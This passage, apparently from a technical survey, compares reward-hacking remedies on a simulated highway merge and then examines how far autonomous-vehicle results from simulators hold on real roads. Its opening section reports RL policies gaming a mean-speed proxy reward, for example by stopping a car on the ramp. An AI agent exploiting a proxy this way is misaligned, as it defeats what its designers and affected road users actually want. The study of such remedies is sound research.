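The table gives the median true reward from five training runs on the merge. For each penalty, it shows the result at the strength that worked best.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Mean speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Mean speed, penalty for unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Mean speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
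| True reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did about 25 times as badly as the reference. With the full penalty, it beat the reference and closed 84% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalizing only unusual actions, which resembles the method developers commonly use for language models, did almost as well here. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty can't guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. For example, a car that brakes a little harder at every step soon comes to a halt.

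However, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have. Too weak a penalty did much more harm than too strong a one. At half the best strength, the median was still −1.35, but the spread was so wide that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best strength, the median was −54.35. At five times the best strength, the highest the theory recommends, the result was −1.85, still better than the reference. A designer who doesn't know r would therefore have done reasonably well on this merge by choosing the strongest recommended penalty.

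### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow for more uncertainty about the true reward. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest score, which is a *max-min* problem.

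The opponent's best choice has an exact formula, so no second agent has to learn it. If P is the policy's expected proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's, the agent maximises

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This closely resembles the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, except for the P² under the root. A policy can't raise its proxy reward by P without a χ² of at least P², so only the χ² above that minimum counts against it. In the example above, with r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.41.

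Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. They compared both versions with the earlier method on the same merge, and trained the earlier method with a more thorough estimate of χ² as well. The true rewards below are on a different scale from those in the previous table. The worst case is given in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, which is at zero by definition.

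| Policy | True reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −19,600 |
| The same, with a better estimate of χ² | −799 | −13,500 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 |
| Max-min with known features | −675 | −11,900 |

The max-min policy improved the worst case by a factor of 73, but the earlier method still had the best true reward. Which result matters more depends on how far a designer trusts the proxy. Even the most robust policy had a worst case of −268, far below zero, so it is not guaranteed to beat the reference policy.

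The version with known features did reach a positive worst case of +0.20 when the opponent could choose only weighted sums of the proxy's own features. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time, the worst case fell to −0.12. The guarantee failed under the same kind of mistake that had stopped the car earlier, a reward built on the wrong concept.

The max-min method is also sensitive to the value of r that the designer assumes. Of eight values from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a higher true reward than the reference policy. The policies trained with the other six were still reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The earlier method beat the reference at six of the eight corresponding settings, although these covered only a narrow range of penalty strengths. In the newer method's favour, Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.3 by the worst-case result, without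 looking at the true reward, and a designer could do the same in practice.

### Does the merge tell us about other agents?

The simulated merge is a good place to study reward hacking because researchers know the true objective and can see the failure. This is much harder with a language model. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a language model, they had to use a larger learned reward model as the "true" reward, and they found that an agent could exploit that reward model too. The penalty still helped there, as it did in their pandemic and insulin simulations, so the evidence for it isn't limited to traffic.

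The merge is also limited as a test because its failure, a stopped car, is obvious to anyone who looks, whereas the worrying cases elsewhere are those in which a bad result looks like a good one. The policies are simple, as in many traffic studies, and none of them has to plan a long task or explain its actions. The sudden changes on the merge show that a trend among small agents can be a poor guide to larger ones, but they can't be used to predict whether a different kind of agent would change its behaviour, or at what size.

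Another objection is that the researchers chose a faulty reward and made sure it would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned the training settings mainly so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the experiment therefore can't show how often reward hacking happens. Engineers designing a merge controller may well use a better reward. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) scores the mean speeds on the highway and on the merging lane separately and penalises the time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed. Under such a reward, the agent's penalty would grow with every second that a car stayed parked on the ramp.

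Good rewards are hard to write even when people know what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic rules. Even with an extremely detailed description of the right reward, the model often wrote one that was no better aligned with it than when it had no description. They measured alignment by how similarly the written reward and the true one ranked 500 recorded runs. Those runs came from agents training on the true reward, so they may include few of the strange behaviours that a faulty reward encourages. A reward could therefore score well and still have a loophole.

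Written records could make such mistakes easier to catch. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers document what a system optimises, why they chose that objective and what evidence would count against their assumptions, and that they update the document after deployment. For the merge, developers might record that they used mean speed as a proxy for commute time and that someone should check the waiting times on the ramp.

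A more specific weakness of both remedies is that they depend on the reference policy. For theirs, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, which also moves the background cars, so the reference policy fits the surrounding traffic unusually well. It already merges competently, and the new policy starts as a copy of it. On a real road, the reference would have to come from recordings of people, who drive in many different ways and sometimes do stop on ramps.

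The traffic tests also cover only a single merge, so they don't show how well the penalty would work on a large network where ordinary behaviour varies between junctions. An agent with a new kind of task may have no competent reference policy to imitate. A penalty for departing from a poor one would hold the agent back, and even a policy that beat the reference could fall far short of what its designers wanted.

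## Do results from simulation hold for real vehicles?

Nearly all the violation rates in the earlier sections come from simulators. How far they hold on the road depends on the *reality gap*, the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the real world. Researchers measure the gap by running the same driving software in both and comparing the results. Real-world runs take a lot of work, so most comparisons use a handful of runs per situation. These comparisons suggest that simulation is good at identifying dangerous situations but poor at predicting how often a real vehicle will fail.

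### Where the gap comes from

Real sensors miss objects or put them in the wrong place. Real brakes, tyres and steering don't respond exactly as modelled. The driving software may run more slowly on the car's computer than on the researcher's, so its commands arrive late. Other road users hesitate and misjudge in ways that simulated ones don't. The researcher may also choose situations that are harder or easier than those on the road, or include them more often than they occur there, and this error would remain even if the simulator reproduced each situation perfectly.

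The kind of simulator limits which of these a study can examine at all.

| Source of the gap | SUMO | CARLA | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | No, the agent normally gets exact positions | Partly, with simulated cameras, radar and lidar | No, if the software gets recorded positions instead of images |
| Vehicle dynamics | Hardly, beyond limits on acceleration and braking | Partly, with a model of friction and suspension | Only as far as the simulator models the ego vehicle |
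| Timing | Only delays that the researcher adds | Partly, if the complete driving software runs alongside | Only delays that the researcher adds |
| Other road users | They react according to a formula | They mostly follow scripts or simple rules | They behave like real people but don't really react to the ego vehicle |
| Choice of scenarios | Any traffic the researcher specifies | Any scene the researcher builds | Real situations, few of them dangerous |

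Even when a simulator includes one of these factors, a researcher can only vary it and see whether the result changes. Ma and colleagues' test with random position errors showed that their constraint still held with errors of that size, but not that real sensors make errors of that kind. A camera system that overlooks a pedestrian for a whole second makes a very different kind of error. Researchers have to drive a real vehicle to measure how far its results differ from those in simulation.

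### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether situations that are dangerous in simulation are also dangerous on a track. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The study went as follows:

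1. The researchers drove around GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and recorded laser scans and photographs. From these they built a digital copy of the site for the LGSVL Simulator, which supplies Apollo with simulated sensor data.
2. They described the situation in Scenic, a programming language for random traffic scenes. Three quantities varied: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds).
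3. They set a safety rule that the centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.
4. A program drew 1,294 combinations of the three quantities, simulated each one and recorded the smallest distance. About 2% of the combinations broke the rule.
5. The researchers selected seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were safe by a wide margin.
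6. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform, and the real car drove through each case two to five times.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. The results of the 23 runs they report are:

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
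| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight track runs tested cases that were unsafe in simulation. Five were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Another 15 runs tested cases that were safe in simulation, and 14 of them (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The exception was a very near miss at 1.94 m, in a case where the simulated car had stayed 5.85 m away.

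The car hit the dummy in the run where the smallest distance between them was 2.06 m, yet in two other runs the distance was smaller and they did not touch. This happened because the distance is measured from the centre of the car, which is much longer than it is wide. A pedestrian two metres from the centre is touching the bumper if they are in front of the car, but is about a metre away from the car if they are beside it.

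In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car kept further away than the simulated one had. The simulation was pessimistic on average, but it understated the danger in the other six runs, where the real car came closer.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and identified a likely cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the impact. In four runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In the remaining run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. If these causes are right, only one of the six failures began with the sensors, and a simulator without cameras might have exposed some of the others.

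Part of the gap came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position data, fed the pedestrian's actual timing into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They measured the largest deviation between trajectories with the *Skorokhod metric*, which combines differences in position and time into one number. A shift of 1 m at a single point gives a value of 1, as does a shift of 1 s throughout. The real runs differed from their simulations by 5.1 to 10.9, while the five simulations of a run differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7.

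Correcting the timing therefore left most of the gap in place. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not set off from the real car's starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the starting position slightly. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

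### How much do 23 runs settle?

For five unsafe runs out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of unsafe runs is 24% to 91%. If the true rate were 24%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more unsafe runs, and if it were 91%, the same chance of five or fewer. For 14 safe runs out of 15, the interval for the true rate of safe runs is 68% to 99.8%. The two cases that were safe by a wide margin had only five runs between them, all safe. A car that broke the rule in 45% of such runs would still have a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of completing all five safely.

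These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. Four runs of the same case share the same pedestrian timing, so they provide less information than four runs of different cases. The researchers also picked the cases by hand, taking the unsafe ones from a single cluster and leaving out others that the platform could not easily reproduce. The 62.5% figure therefore does not estimate how often simulated failures in general turn out to be real.

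The difference between the two groups is somewhat more certain than either group's rate. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a split as uneven as five violations in eight runs against one in 15 would occur about once in 116 times. But this again assumes that the runs are independent. If each case is counted only once, both unsafe cases and one of the five safe cases produced a violation, and there would be a one in seven probability of both unsafe cases being among those three by chance.

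The method worked well for finding failures. Eight track runs using cases from the simulator produced five violations. If the share of unsafe cases on the track were also 2%, a team choosing cases at random would need about 50 runs, or two days' work for eight people, to expect one violation.

### Sensors or dynamics?

A track test changes the sensors, the vehicle and the timing all at once. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced them in stages. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles and tested it in four ways:

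- *Software in the loop*: the sensors and the car are both simulated.
- *Vehicle in the loop*: a real car drives on a real track, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- *Mixed reality*: a real car drives with its real sensors, and a program inserts simulated obstacles into their data.
- *Real world*: the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The tests used two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. Neither system failed on the easy layout in any mode. The harder layout had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

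| Layout and system | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard layout, camera network | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout, modular system | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular system | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

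On the hard layout, pure simulation overestimated failures for one system and underestimated them for the other. The camera network failed every simulated run but no real ones, while the modular system passed every simulated run but failed half its real ones. For the camera network, using a real car with simulated images did not reduce the mismatch at all, but using real images with inserted obstacles removed it. The network had learned from real images, and the simulator's images looked quite different.

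Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the modular system with its depth sensor bypassed, giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, whereas it had failed in four of eight real runs when it relied on the sensor. A study that gives its agent exact positions, as most SUMO studies do, would therefore have missed these failures.

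The car's movements in simulation were inaccurate too. The real car's left turns had a radius of 1.79 m, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 m smaller. For right turns, the error was only 0.16 m, and the researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns. With exact obstacle positions, however, the simulated car followed almost the same path as the real one, so these errors had little effect on this track.

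The samples are again small. On the hard layout, the camera network had five failures on one side of the comparison between simulation and reality and none on the other. If the two had the same failure rate, a split like this in a given direction would occur only once in 252 times. A result like the modular system's missed failures would occur once in 26 times. The perfect match between mixed reality and the real world is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four failures out of eight are compatible with a true rate from 16% to 84%.

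A model car in a room with static obstacles also differs greatly from a car in traffic. The researchers expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators. In the lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026), one of them now calls the perception gap the dominant source of failure. His group has started tests with a Volkswagen Passat.

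Volvo Cars has compared simulation with a full-size car in tests that largely excluded sensor differences. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) gave the simulated car ideal sensors and adjusted their range to match what the real car had detected on the track. They also set its initial speed to the average of the real runs. The tests covered a stationary obstacle, a car cutting in, and a car changing lanes to reveal a stationary obstacle it had been hiding.

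| Quantity | Typical error of the simulation in single runs |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2% to 9% |
| Distance to the obstacle or other car | 5% to 44% |
| Forward acceleration and braking | 15% to 37% |

The largest errors occurred in two runs of the third test that had not gone well on the track. Most correlations between simulated and real measurements exceeded 0.9, but correlation can be high even when the simulated values are wrong. If a simulated car always braked half as hard as the real one, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Fei and colleagues therefore also report the relative errors in the table. These errors suggest that once the software has the obstacle's position, simulation can predict the car's speed well and its braking less well. Errors should therefore be larger in studies that count hard braking as a near miss than in studies that measure travel time.

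### Do people drive the same way in a simulator?

The gap between simulation and reality that comes from other road users is harder to measure, because nobody can ask motorway drivers to repeat a scene. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) used CARLA to rebuild scenes from exiD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and had 25 people drive through them in a driving simulator.

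When another car cut in, participants braked realistically in 89% of cases. Simple lane changes also closely resembled the recorded ones. Manoeuvres that required planning ahead matched real driving least well. Participants started them an average of 27 frames too early and in 26% of cases didn't carry them out. Rebling and colleagues attribute this largely to the simulator's narrow field of view and lack of a rear view.

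The result is about human drivers, but it also matters for the programmed traffic used in most safety studies if researchers collect data for driver models in such simulators. That data should be more reliable for how hard a driver brakes when someone cuts in than for when a driver decides to change lanes. This is a problem for studies of merging, because a driver on the main road who moves over early to make room is doing the kind of planning that transferred badly from simulator to road.

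### When simulators disagree

Real tests are expensive, so some researchers compare simulators with one another instead. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping network in three simulators, on the same 70 m road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

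Their method, MultiSim, uses this disagreement to search for failures. A genetic algorithm generates roads, and the program runs each one in two simulators. It favours roads on which the car does badly in both and gives lower priority to those on which it fails in only one. The researchers call a failure *valid* if it occurs in all three simulators. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, and 47% for a search in one simulator. To save time, Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads would give different results in the simulators, so that the search could skip them.

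More than half of the failures from a single simulator, then, did not recur in the others. A developer could spend days on each of these, looking for a fault that the car may not have. But agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a result holds for a real car either. If all three draw clean, bright lane markings, a car can pass in all of them and still fail on a real road where the markings have worn away. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which introduced the earlier method, reports that two simulators together predicted failures better than either alone, but it checked the predictions against a digital twin, which is itself a simulation.

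Along with false alarms, the filter also removes any real failure that only one of the simulators models correctly. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that false alarms may be tolerable in practice, whereas a hazard that simulation misses can be catastrophic. An ensemble is therefore a good way to decide which failures to try first on a track, but it doesn't justify dismissing the rest.

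### Runs that change when repeated

Repeating a test in the same simulator can give different results. Paired comparisons with and without a safety mechanism rely on the same seed producing the same traffic, which may not happen in CARLA. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between repeated tests with identical starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as causes. The driving software can also cause variation. Fremont and colleagues' repeated simulations differed even though the LGSVL Simulator is deterministic, either because the Apollo driving software exchanges messages with the simulator without fixed timing or because Apollo itself varies.

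Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

That is enough to make a comparison of rare events unreliable. Suppose an agent crashes in 20 of 1,000 runs, and 1% of all runs end differently when repeated. A second set of runs with the same seeds would lose about five of those crashes and gain about five new ones. If the researcher had added a safety mechanism that had no effect before the second set, it would seem to have prevented about five crashes and caused about five others. Researchers can measure this variation by running the unprotected agent twice on every seed before they interpret the comparison.

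Discarding flaky tests, as the 2022 study did, makes a data set cleaner but not more representative. It removes near misses, because tests that end close to the line between passing and failing are the most likely to change result from run to run. Fremont and colleagues suggest using the variation instead. A case that gives the same result every time is more likely to be reproducible on the track, and one that varies a lot may mean that the driving software is too sensitive to small differences.

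### The probability of failure per scenario

A developer who has run thousands of simulated scenarios still needs to know how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues argue that counting the scenarios tested or the failures found cannot answer this. They propose to estimate the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in operation. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event of interest. If the scenarios fall into types, the probability is

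θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

where pᵢ is the share of type i in real driving and θᵢ is the probability of failure within that type.

Suppose ordinary car-following makes up 95% of scenarios, cut-ins 4.9% and hesitating pedestrians 0.1%, and the autonomous car fails in 0.01%, 0.2% and 5% of them respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.0095% + 0.0098% + 0.005%, or about one in 4,100 scenarios. If pedestrians actually hesitate three times as often as the developer assumed, the true rate is about 40% higher than this estimate, even if every simulated run was perfectly accurate.

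The formula also helps to compare two ways of testing. In *scenario-based* testing, the developer divides driving into types and tests each one. In *mile-based* testing, the car drives and meets scenarios as they come. Zhao and colleagues show that which method finds a fault faster depends on where the fault lies, though developers often assume that scenario-based testing is faster.

With a budget of 1,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, scenario-based testing can run ten tests of each type. If a fault causes a failure in 5% of the scenarios of one type, these tests have a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testing 1,000 random scenarios has only a 5% chance of finding the fault if this type makes up 0.1% of real driving, but is almost certain to find it if the type makes up 20%. Scenario-based testing is therefore better for finding faults in rare situations, while random driving is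 better for finding the faults that would cause the most failures.

### Combining simulated and real results

Real tests are scarce and simulated ones plentiful, but Zhao and colleagues explain why their results can't simply be added together. The difference between a simulated and a real estimate of θ has three parts: random error in the simulated sample, random error in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More runs of both kinds reduce the random errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

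They propose to accept a simulator if its estimate is close enough to the one from road scenarios, and illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs, which also yields a slightly higher near-miss rate, raises the confidence to 91%. The developer then improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which just meets the 95% requirement. A final batch of 50,000 simulated runs gives a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

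That last interval describes only the near-miss rate in the simulator, and the road result of 3.4% lies outside it. The developer knows only that the road rate is probably within 2 percentage points of the simulated rate, a margin equal to 70% of the simulated rate. More simulation cannot fix this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. Adjusting a simulator until it agrees with those same scenarios is also risky, because after enough attempts one version will pass by luck.

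The check is almost useless for crashes. If the real crash rate is one in 10,000 scenarios and the simulated rate is one in a million, both samples will probably contain no crashes, and the simulator will pass even though its crash rate is too low by a factor of 100. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want to use Bayesian statistics to combine the test results with prior evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, but leave this to future work.

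A simpler way to combine the two kinds of test is to repeat each road scenario in the simulator and use the difference in results as a correction. Suppose the developer does this with the 500 road scenarios, and the simulator produces 14 near misses, 12 of them in scenarios that were also near misses on the road. The simulator has missed five near misses that happened on the road and produced two that did not, so its rate is too low by three in 500, or 0.6 percentage points. Adding this to the 2.83% from the large batch gives 3.43%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 4.5%. That interval is about a third narrower than the 1.8% to 5.0% from the road data alone.

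If the simulator's 14 near misses had all occurred in scenarios that went smoothly on the road, its overall rate and the corrected estimate would be the same, but the interval would widen to between 1.2% and 5.6%. The developer would have done better to ignore the simulator. Simulated runs are useful for estimating a real rate when they fail in the same scenarios as the real car, and comparing two overall rates doesn't test this. The calculation also assumes that the large batch contains the same mix of scenarios as the road.

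### Which claims transfer best?

The claim that a particular failure exists transfers best, mainly because a single unsafe run on a track is enough to confirm it. Until then the failure is only a possibility, since three of the eight track runs of Fremont and colleagues' unsafe cases went well, and so did every real run of the camera network that had failed in simulation. Simulation is much weaker evidence that a system has no failures of some kind. The modular system had a perfect simulated record on the hard layout, yet it had a sensor problem that no number of further simulated runs would have revealed.

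When a simulator is used to compare the safety of two mechanisms, some of its errors cancel out, but only those that affect both mechanisms equally. If unrealistic background drivers double every crash rate, a shield that halves crashes in simulation still halves them on the road. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' hard layout, however, the modular system did far better than the camera network in simulation but worse in the real runs. The two systems used different sensors, and the simulator overestimated the modular system's performance and underestimated the camera network's.

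A safety mechanism can make a comparison in simulation misleading in the same way. A shield that receives exact positions in SUMO depends on them more than the policy it protects, so its performance can drop further when the positions come from a camera. None of these studies ran the same vehicle with and without a safety mechanism both in simulation and in reality, so the case for trusting such comparisons rests more on reasoning than on measurement. That case is strongest when the two versions use the same sensors and the advantage persists under added delay, position errors and different background drivers.

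Absolute violation rates transfer worst to real vehicles, because they are accurate only if the simulator models the sensors, dynamics, timing, road users and mix of scenarios correctly, or if its errors happen to cancel. When a merging study reports that a shield cut collisions from 2% to 1%, the reduction is a reasonable hypothesis about real cars, but the 1% rate describes only the simulator.

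## What do developers and regulators accept as evidence from simulation?

Developers use simulation to find faults, to check new versions of their software and to argue that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. The safety argument needs the strongest evidence, because everyone else has to rely on a simulator that usually only the developer can run. European and United Nations rules let manufacturers use virtual tests in this argument only if they show that the simulator is credible, but the rules don't specify how accurate it has to be.

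### What Waymo tests and what it publishes

In a 2021 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the human drivers in each simulation with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, no crash occurred. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided the crash in 82% of simulations and made it less severe in another 10%. In the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

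The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because drivers who start fatal crashes have often been speeding, drinking or ignoring a red light, and software removes those causes simply by obeying the law. The second result is a better test of skill because somebody else creates the danger.

Waymo later compared its software with a *reference driver*, a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. The model brakes or steers after a delay that depends on how the conflict develops. In reconstructed crashes, the reference driver avoided 62.5% of collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that Waymo's method for collision-avoidance tests connects the scenarios and the pass mark to a defined objective. That is an advantage over a count of simulated crashes, which has no pass mark. But the result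 depends on the assumed reaction time. At 20 m/s, a reference driver who reacts 0.3 seconds later travels another 6 m before braking, which can turn a near miss into a crash and make the software look better by comparison.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates the scene itself. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos to produce interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

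- They can change how the ego vehicle drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.
- They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a different time of day, different weather or a completely new scene in words.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with camera and lidar data. Published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

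Waymo claims that its generated scenes are highly realistic and let it prepare its software for events its cars have never encountered. Its announcement supports this with videos but no measurements. Waymo could fairly easily test the claim on a street its cars have already driven, by generating lidar data from the camera images alone and comparing them with the recorded lidar. For a scene with an elephant, there may be no real recording to compare. If the generated elephant is easier to detect than a real one, the software could pass the simulated test but fail on the road. A failure in simulation would be more useful, because engineers could check whether the fault behind it is plausible.

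Waymo also says that the World Model stays realistic when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded route, whereas methods that only reconstruct a scene break down because they have no recording of the new view. This partly answers Rahmani and colleagues' warning about such departures, but the claim is about how the scene looks. Waymo gives no figures on whether the other simulated drivers react as people would.

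Outsiders can read the methods Waymo uses for reconstructed crashes and check its on-road record against official crash reports, but they cannot rerun its software in its simulator, choose the scenes or see how often it fails in them. The billions of virtual miles that Waymo says its software has driven are therefore weak evidence of safety, because outsiders don't know how many of those miles were difficult or what happened in them.

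### Waabi's case for measuring realism

Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving truck company Waabi, argues in *Simulator realism* (2025) that developers must measure how realistic a simulator is before they use its results to show that a vehicle is safe. She considers a simulator realistic if the software drives the same way in it as on the road, regardless of how the images look. She thinks an unrealistic simulator can still catch bugs in a new software version, but can't show where the system will fail or how safe it is.

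She rejects the common method of comparing overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard. The totals may match although the causes differ. In her example, the simulated vehicle brakes because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowds, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a highway. Her alternative is to compare individual runs:

1. The developer records a real drive and builds a digital copy of it, including the weather, the road and the movements of everyone nearby.
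2. The simulator starts from this copy. The same release of the driving software then takes over, usually for tens of seconds, and the other road users react to it.
3. The developer measures how far the simulated path is from the real one.

The realism score is (1 − average relative distance) × 100. Urtasun reports 99.7% for Waabi's own simulator and calls this "irrefutable evidence" that it reproduces real driving.

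That conclusion is much too strong. Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% on a 600 m drive is 1.8 m, which hardly matters on an open highway but can decide whether a vehicle hits a pedestrian. The average may also include a few very poor matches. A simulator that scores 100% in 990 drives and 70% in the other ten averages 99.7%. Urtasun gives neither the number of paired drives nor the spread of their scores.

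Urtasun's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All of them show a truck changing lanes or making room for others, and none shows an emergency. Developers can record plenty of ordinary driving but, as she says, often can't recreate dangerous situations for a test. Paired drives therefore measure realism mainly in ordinary driving, where a safety argument needs it least. Test tracks can fill part of the gap; Fremont and colleagues, for example, used a pedestrian dummy in their track tests.

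Even so, paired runs are a better check than matching totals, and her demand that every developer publish a realism figure goes further than Waymo's announcement of the World Model. The figure would be more useful if it gave separate errors for ordinary driving, hard braking and near misses, along with the number of runs.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members are expected to consider adding it to their own law. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

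The UN Regulation (draft Regulation No. 185) is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) legal notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months. It would then take effect immediately, probably at the end of January 2027. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) gave a date about one month after the vote, which the notice rules out.

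In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it.

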